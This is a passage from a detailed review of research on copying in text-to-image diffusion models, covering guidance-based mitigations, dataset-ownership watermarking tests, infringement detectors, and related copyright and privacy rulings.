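Chen and colleagues designed one correction for each cause of copying on their list:

$$G_{spe} = -s_1\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big)$$
$$G_{dup} = -s_2\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_N) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big)$$
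$$G_{sim} = c_3\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\sigma_t$$

Despecification guidance, $G_{spe}$, weakens the effect of an overly specific prompt by reversing part of the ordinary guidance. Caption deduplication guidance, $G_{dup}$, steers away from what the caption (encoded as $e_N$) of the nearest training picture would produce. If that caption triggers the copying, this steers directly away from the copy. Dissimilarity guidance, $G_{sim}$, uses the gradient of the similarity score, which is the direction of change that would make the image more similar to that training picture. Since the sampler subtracts predicted noise, adding the gradient to the noise makes the image less similar.

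The strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ grow with $\sigma_t$, but their sum cannot exceed the guidance strength $s$ minus 1. The dissimilarity term has no such cap. With $s = 7.5$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ can remove at most 6.5, so a strength of at least 1 remains if the nearest picture's caption is the same as the user's prompt. The prompt then still guides the image, but the model may still copy. Zhao and colleagues measured an average SSCD of 0.571 on memorized prompts at strength 1 with no remedy.

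The threshold varies over the run:

$$\lambda_t = a + (b-a)e^{-ct}$$

Early guesses are blurry and have low similarity scores even when a copy is forming, so the similarity threshold starts low and rises as the picture becomes clearer. For CIFAR-10, AMG intervenes when the nL2 distance is below about 1.95 early on and below 1.5 by the end, which is still stricter than the 1.4 cut-off that defines a copy. Early intervention changes the layout and leaves the fine detail to form normally. With a constant threshold, AMG sometimes acted so late that it lowered the similarity score by adding noise to the background.

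With AMG, no output from Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an SSCD score above 0.5. The table also gives Chen and colleagues' results with one correction left out at a time. They multiply CLIP scores by 100, so 28.04 corresponds to 0.2804 in the other papers.

| Version | Outputs above SSCD 0.5 | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 44.85% | 28.04 | 106.41 |
| Full AMG | 0% | 26.98 | 99.12 |
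| Without dissimilarity guidance | 31.62% | 27.18 | 87.10 |
| Without caption deduplication guidance | 0% | 26.67 | 119.13 |
| Without despecification guidance | 0% | 26.17 | 120.48 |

Dissimilarity guidance contributes most to preventing copies, and the other two corrections reduce the damage it causes. A stronger setting also met the stricter threshold of 0.4, with a CLIP score of 26.72. Among the methods that randomize the prompt, the best at suppressing copies still left 15.07% of outputs above 0.5 and reduced the CLIP score to 22.63. Chen and colleagues did not test the remedies of Wen and colleagues or Ren and colleagues.

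For CIFAR-10 pictures generated without a prompt, the share of copies fell from 0.93% to zero, and FID improved slightly, from 7.44 to 7.25. Image quality depended on the similarity trigger. When Chen and colleagues applied the guidance at every step regardless of similarity, FID rose to 257, meaning the pictures no longer statistically resembled the real ones.

Unlike the remedies in Lyu's papers, AMG needs access to the training data during generation. An exact SSCD search at every step is impractical for LAION-5B, which contains billions of pictures. Chen and colleagues instead retrieve the 1,000 closest pictures by CLIP features, then pick the one with the highest SSCD score. They acknowledge a small risk of missing the true nearest picture. Their evaluation uses the same kind of search, so it could miss the same picture. Users can reduce the risk for particular works by supplying the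 works' web addresses, so that the program always checks those works.

The claim of "memorization-free" output also applies only to the chosen similarity measure and cut-off. AMG lowers the same score that Chen and colleagues then use to count copies, and the background noise in the constant-threshold test shows that a score can fall without the picture changing meaningfully. Evaluation with a separate measure or human judges would provide stronger evidence.

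Another group's results suggest that AMG can weaken the match between output and prompt much more than the small loss seen on Stable Diffusion. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models through Anti-Memorization Guidance*, applied it to Stable Audio Open, which generates sound from text. Average similarity to the training tracks fell from 0.69 to 0.40, but the score for how well the sound matched the prompt also fell, from 0.32 to 0.14. They tested only 60 examples, in a different medium and with their own settings, so the results are weak evidence of how AMG would perform on images.

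### A retest on strongly memorized prompts

Zhao and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Google DeepMind, retested both inference-time remedies from Lyu's papers. They argue that many prompts in Webster's collection produce images that only weakly resemble training images, which makes any remedy look good on average. They therefore kept only prompts with an SSCD score above 0.7. This left 72 prompts for verbatim copies and 143 for template copies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 96 for template copies on version 2.0.

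They also propose their own method, GUARD, which makes three noise predictions at each step. The first uses an empty prompt, the second uses the prompt as usual, and the third uses the prompt with reduced attention to any token that gets an unusually large amount. GUARD steers towards the third prediction and away from the second. Unlike Ren and colleagues' method, it selects the tokens separately for each prompt.

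Each cell in the table gives SSCD, CLIP score and FID, in that order.

| Remedy | Verbatim, v1.4 | Template, v1.4 | Template, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 / 0.346 / 243 | 0.776 / 0.219 / 259 | 0.735 / 0.215 / 303 |
| Changed encoding (Wen) | 0.115 / 0.267 / 163 | 0.545 / 0.188 / 210 | 0.260 / 0.183 / 189 |
| Redirected attention (Ren) | 0.113 / 0.258 / 165 | 0.602 / 0.184 / 222 | 0.356 / 0.188 / 208 |
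| GUARD | 0.079 / 0.266 / 158 | 0.517 / 0.186 / 211 | 0.193 / 0.183 / 213 |

Both older methods nearly eliminate verbatim copying, but template copying on version 1.4 is much harder to suppress. With either method, the average image still scores above 0.5, the threshold several papers use for a likely copy. GUARD does only slightly better, and a method that adjusts the starting noise did better than all three, with a score of 0.479.

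Zhao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the summary tokens. Masking the end token helps with verbatim copying because that token receives far more attention there than it does with ordinary prompts. In their analysis of template copying on version 2.0, the end token received no more attention than usual, and less early in the run. This fits the finding by Ren and colleagues that template copying depends more on the prompt's words, which the mask they use does not cover.

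An appendix also tests Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different kind of network, a transformer. Ren and colleagues' method, as published, does not apply to this model. On the 39 prompts with an SSCD score above 0.3, GUARD lowered the average score from 0.337 to 0.168, while Wen and colleagues' method lowered it only to 0.303. But 0.337 is already well below the usual cut-offs for a copy, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods would handle real copying on newer models.

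### Why the reported costs differ

The original papers report little loss of quality, while the retest shows large drops in the CLIP score. Much of this difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues chose the settings. They allowed each method's CLIP score to fall up to 15% below a reference score, then reported the setting with the lowest SSCD within that limit. Most methods ended up close to the limit, so the table doesn't show the smallest drop in CLIP score that each method could have achieved.

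When Zhao and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best CLIP scores, the two older methods scored 0.299 and 0.301 on verbatim prompts. Average SSCD was about 0.33, still far below the original 0.875. On template prompts for version 1.4, the same choice left SSCD at about 0.66 for both methods, so a gentle setting does little to suppress copying there.

Without a remedy, the verbatim copies had a CLIP score of 0.346, while pictures generated from a sample of training captions averaged 0.299. Some of the drop in score with a remedy therefore reflects the loss of the copy itself. Compared with 0.299, the method of Wen and colleagues lowers the score by about 11% at its strongest setting, rather than the 23% implied by the table.

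The original evaluations were also more limited. Wen and colleagues showed that their method had a better trade-off than random tokens, which are a weak baseline. Ren and colleagues reported FID and running time for their inference-time remedy, but no CLIP score. They calculated FID on memorized prompts and 500 ordinary ones together, and it improved when they applied the remedy. Their explanation is that many memorized prompts produce similar images, so removing the copies makes the whole set more varied.

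FID improved in the retest, probably for the same reason, even though the pictures matched their prompts less well. But in Jain and colleagues' test with 200 repeated pictures, FID got worse almost in step with the fall in copying, whichever remedy they used. The copies may have kept FID low by resembling the real pictures in the comparison. A change in FID alone therefore can't show whether a remedy has harmed the pictures.

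These differences do not explain everything. On all 500 of Webster's prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that the method of Ren and colleagues reduced average SSCD from 0.524 to 0.350 and the CLIP score from 0.257 to 0.223. Jain and colleagues had found less copying and almost no loss with the same method, model and source of prompts. Different settings or code may be responsible, but neither paper resolves the conflict.

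### Newer methods that keep more of the prompt

Research in late 2026 tries to suppress copying without weakening the whole prompt. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) spread attention across neighbouring tokens during the early steps, then strengthen the prompt's words. On versions 1.4 and 2.0, their method at one setting achieved a lower SSCD and a higher CLIP score than every setting they tried for Ren and colleagues' method. This suggests that the older method's loss of prompt match is partly avoidable.

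Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, narrow the target to individual heads, which compute attention separately within each cross-attention layer. In the first four layers, turning down the three heads whose attention changed most between the real and empty prompts greatly reduced copying, while turning down the three that changed least did almost nothing. Their method removes only what the prompt adds to the output of the heads that changed most.

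Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence against targeting only selected heads to suppress verbatim copies. When they changed attention only in selected heads, SSCD fell no lower than about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 when they changed all heads in the chosen layers. The two teams selected and changed heads differently, so both results could be right.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Joo and colleagues include AMG in their main comparisons. The AMG paper reports the share of outputs above a cut-off, while the other two report average SSCD on other sets of prompts, so we cannot use the published figures to rank AMG against the remedies in Lyu's papers.

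## What the work can settle in copyright and privacy disputes

A dispute over an image generator can depend on whether the developer trained on a particular dataset, whether an output copies protected material, and whether the model itself contains a copy or personal data. Lyu has co-authored papers that offer evidence on the first two. Her work on memorization is also relevant to the third, but courts and regulators have to decide what counts as a copy.

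### Was a dataset used?

Picture owners who suspect a developer of using their work usually can't see the training set. A near-copy in the output is strong evidence that the model trained on that picture. But most training pictures never reappear, so finding no copies proves little. Another approach, membership inference, uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it trained on a given picture. The best method had a success rate of only 66.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with full access to the model.

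*DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), on which Lyu is the corresponding author, cites that figure as a reason for a different approach. Before publishing the pictures, the owner warps them so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model trained on them learns to reproduce the warp. The owner also trains a classifier to recognize the warp. To test a suspect model, the owner generates 50 pictures with it and counts how many the classifier flags. The test requires only the model's outputs, so it could work on a closed service.

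A statistical test then decides whether the count is high enough. The owner concludes that the model trained on the dataset if

$$\sqrt{N-1}\,(\alpha - \beta - \tau) > t\,\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of generated pictures, $\alpha$ is the share flagged as warped, and $\beta$ is the classifier's false-alarm rate on unwarped pictures. The safety margin $\tau$ is 5 percentage points, and $t$ is a standard statistical cut-off, about 1.68 for 50 pictures. If the classifier never raises a false alarm, at least 7 of 50 pictures must be flagged to meet the condition. In the experiments, the classifier flagged on average 91.2% of pictures from models trained on the protected data, well above that threshold, and 5.1% from other models.

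The basic version warps every picture. A second version warps only 20% of them and adds the meaningless word "tq" to the start of their captions, so that the warp appears when a prompt starts with "tq". This works only if the developer trains on the owner's captions. Without the trigger word, the signal fades quickly as the share of warped pictures falls. When the owner warped only 10% of the pictures, 12% of outputs showed the warp, just below the level needed for detection.

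*EnTruth* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses template memorization instead. Most of the team, including the first author, are from Michigan State University, while Lyu and two colleagues are from Sony AI. A dataset owner generates a scene containing a billboard or screen, puts a different picture on it in each copy, and adds the copies to the dataset with a trigger token in their captions. If a suspect model generates the same surroundings when given the trigger, it was trained on the dataset.

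The table shows the main results. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and a score of 1 is perfect. FID values are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Pictures altered | Detection | FID without and with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGNOSIS, no trigger | 100% | 100% of models classified correctly | 199 and 218 |
| DIAGNOSIS, trigger word | 20% | 100% of models classified correctly | 199 and 209 |
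| EnTruth, web photographs | 0.5% | F1 of 0.995 to 1.000 | 11.4 and 11.8 |
| EnTruth, sketches | 0.5% | F1 of 0.992 to 1.000 | 51.6 and 64.7 |

DIAGNOSIS raised no false alarms in tests on 360 fine-tuned models, half of them trained on protected data. This is encouraging for a test that might support an accusation, but the models within each setting differed mainly in their random seed, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for unrelated commercial models. The EnTruth paper calls the method's effect on picture quality negligible, which holds for the photographs, but on sketches FID rose by a quarter with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

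EnTruth also works after more of the changes a developer might make to the data. Removing duplicates doesn't remove the planted pictures, because their contents differ. If the developer rewrites the captions, the owner can use the planted subject, such as fruit, as the trigger. With rewritten captions and 30 generated pictures per test, EnTruth kept an F1 of 1.00, while the trigger-word version of DIAGNOSIS fell to 0.63. EnTruth kept a perfect score when the developer used either training-time filter from Lyu's memorization papers. That helps dataset owners, but it also means the filters failed to stop this kind of template memorization.

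Neither test helps with pictures that are already online without a planted pattern. Both papers also used small datasets, in which either the protected pictures made up a sizeable share of the training data or the altered ones made up at least 0.1% of it. A real claim may involve far smaller shares. In a lawsuit reported in Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, the photography company Evox alleges that several developers trained on at least 100,000 of its car pictures. Even if Evox had altered every one, they would be about 0.06% of a training set of 160 million pictures, the size given for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The number of altered pictures may matter more than their share, but neither paper tests this at such a scale.

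A visible watermark can provide similar evidence by accident. *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) was an English High Court case about Stable Diffusion. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge found that early versions of the model, which were trained on watermarked pictures, often generated watermarks.

Proving that a model was trained on a work does not prove that the training was unlawful, though in the United States it can come close. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a finding of infringement against Ross Intelligence for training on Thomson Reuters' legal material. However, Ross made a legal research service, not an image generator. In the Getty case, there was evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's pictures, but Getty dropped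 the training claim because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

### Does an output copy protected material?

A generated picture can show a protected character without matching any single training image, and detectors for memorized prompts may then miss it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with six characters, including Spider-Man, Batman and Super Mario, in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*. Lyu is again the corresponding author, and the paper later appeared at ICML 2025. For each character, the team used a prompt that included the name and a set of prompts, written by GPT-4, that described the character without naming it. Five people then judged whether each picture looked like the character.

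Nearly every picture showed the character when the prompt included the character's name. When the prompt only described the character, 86% to 100% of Midjourney's pictures still showed it, depending on the character, as did 35% to 83% of those from DALL-E 3 on the ChatGPT website. Blocking names is therefore not enough to keep these models from producing the characters.

Their remedy, TRIM, refuses prompts that name a protected character. For other prompts, it generates a picture and asks a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, whether the picture shows anyone on a list of protected characters. If so, it generates the picture again, replacing the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the character's name:

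$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_d) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_d)\big)$$

Here $e_d$ is the encoded name. This version of guidance pushes the picture away from the character instead of away from what an empty prompt would give. On Stable Diffusion XL, TRIM reduced the rate for Spider-Man from 76.6% to 5.8%, and the average CLIP score across five characters fell from 31.67 to 29.71. Steering away from every protected name at once worked much worse, leaving a rate of 42.6% for Spider-Man. TRIM therefore depends on identifying the right character first, and it can't protect a character that isn't on the list.

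*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to compare two pictures more as a court would. The project is based mainly at EPFL in Switzerland, and Lyu is the third of five authors. One vision-language model breaks both pictures into elements such as composition and colour. Another removes elements that copyright does not protect, such as common motifs. Three models then score the similarity of what remains and revise their scores after receiving one another's reasons, and a final model makes the decision.

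CopyJudge matched the researchers' labels on 91.7% of cartoon character pictures, compared with 58.3% for SSCD. On artworks the figures were 93.3% and 90.0%, a difference of two pictures, since each test set had only 60. On a larger set of 4,000 pairs, CopyJudge was right 75.7% of the time, but a detector that flagged nothing would probably have been right about 73% of the time. This is because only about 27% of the pairs seem to count as infringing, judging by the weakest baselines, whose scores match those of a detector that flags everything.

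CopyJudge can also rewrite prompts to avoid copying. On memorized pictures, this lowered its own infringement score from 0.869 to 0.468, while Wen and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.605. The comparison favours CopyJudge because its rewriting uses feedback from the same judge that produces the final score.

Both papers use the word "infringement" for what they measure, but neither compares its labels with court decisions. In the first, it means that people found a picture similar to a character. In CopyJudge's larger test, it means that people gave a pair at least 4 out of 5 for similarity. In court, as Liu and colleagues note, a claimant must also prove that the other side had access to the work. Evidence of training, such as a planted pattern, could help prove access. The user may also have a licence or a defence such as fair use. For example, the licence for the portrait of Ann Graham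 Lotz allows reuse with credit, so whether a near-copy is lawful could depend on a credit line, which would not change its SSCD score.

It is also unclear whether the user or the company is legally responsible for a copy. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports on an opinion in which an adviser to the EU's top court suggests that Google may be responsible when its Gemini model reproduces news articles. Such opinions don't bind the court, and this one concerns text, but by the same reasoning the operator of an image generator could be responsible for the copies it produces.

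### Does the model contain a copy or personal data?

By the end of the Getty trial, the main remaining copyright issue was whether Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy". If it was, Stability could be liable for importing and distributing it in the United Kingdom. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge accepted that making the weights available for download in the UK counted as importation. She also found that if the model was an infringing copy, Stability knew or had reason to know it.

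The claim failed because the judge held that the weights do not store Getty's pictures. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her description of them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She rejected Getty's argument that it was enough for Stability to have copied the pictures while making the model.

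That finding is weaker evidence about memorization than it looks. According to Paul, Weiss, the two sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training data. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a model stores a picture it can reproduce almost exactly, such as those Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Her ruling may also be overturned. In December 2025, in a further High Court ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she allowed Getty to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was a new point on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. The appeal does not cover the claims that Getty abandoned. The judge had the order state that Getty had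 abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them.

A week after the first Getty ruling, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result in GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics in a language model. OpenAI's chatbot had returned lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the model had memorized the works in dispute, while the English court worked from an agreed premise that the weights held no copies.

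The US Copyright Office took a position close to Munich's in its advisory May 2025 report on AI training. It found a strong argument that copying a model's weights can infringe when the model generates material substantially similar to its training data. On this view, whether a model is a copy depends on the work in question, so extracting one photograph would support a claim by its photographer but not by everyone whose work is in the dataset. A high score from Wen and colleagues' detector would probably not be enough on its own to support a claim, because the detector can flag a prompt that yields no near-exact copy.

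European privacy law sets a similar test. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through prompts, by means they are reasonably likely to use. Extraction studies are direct evidence of that chance, since most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion showed recognizable people.

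### Is it enough to block the copies?

Inference-time mitigation changes what a model generates but not its weights, so it might answer a complaint about outputs but not one about what the model contains. The Getty case supports the point about outputs. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. But Getty's decision is not a ruling that blocking is enough, and it doesn't settle liability for copies already made. A mitigation on a company's own service also doesn't restrict users who have downloaded the weights, since they can run the model without it.

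The second half holds if a court follows the Munich ruling, because the reproduction stays in the weights however well the service hides it. It matters less if the English ruling stands, because under that ruling the weights are not an infringing copy. Privacy law is less clear-cut. If a company keeps its weights private, a good filter reduces the chance of obtaining personal data through prompts, which is part of the Board's test. The US Copyright Office likewise treats effective limits on outputs as favouring fair use. So a remedy that leaves the weights unchanged can still affect how the law treats the model.

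Detecting memorization could also create a legal risk. Stability's internal messages about Getty watermarks were part of the evidence that it knew or had reason to know of a problem. If a company ran a memorization detector and kept the results, a claimant might use them as similar evidence.

### Lyu's views and Sony's interests

In her July 2025 interview with Sony AI, Lyu said that training on cleaned data, or on data people have agreed to share, does not guarantee privacy. She said removing sensitive data can create a false sense of security because a model can still leak private information through its outputs or the way it was trained. She argued that developers must build protection in from the start instead of adding it later. Some of her own methods don't meet that standard, because TRIM and the inference-time remedies are added to finished models. Only the training-time filters meet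 it, and they failed to stop EnTruth's templates.

She also said that a product that is legal in Japan might not be legal in the United States or the European Union, so developers should design for the strictest privacy and copyright laws. For a company releasing an image model worldwide, this would currently mean taking the Munich ruling into account and reducing memorization in the weights as well as in the outputs.

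Sony has a commercial stake in these questions. In the interview, Lyu called it a "creator-centric" company for which protecting intellectual property is critical to business value, and the paper on characters lists Sony and Marvel as the owners of Spider-Man. A court might not consider every recognizable Spider-Man an infringement, although a rights holder naturally would. Sony also has reason to want workable rules for developers, since Lyu's team has worked on its own image generators since 2023.
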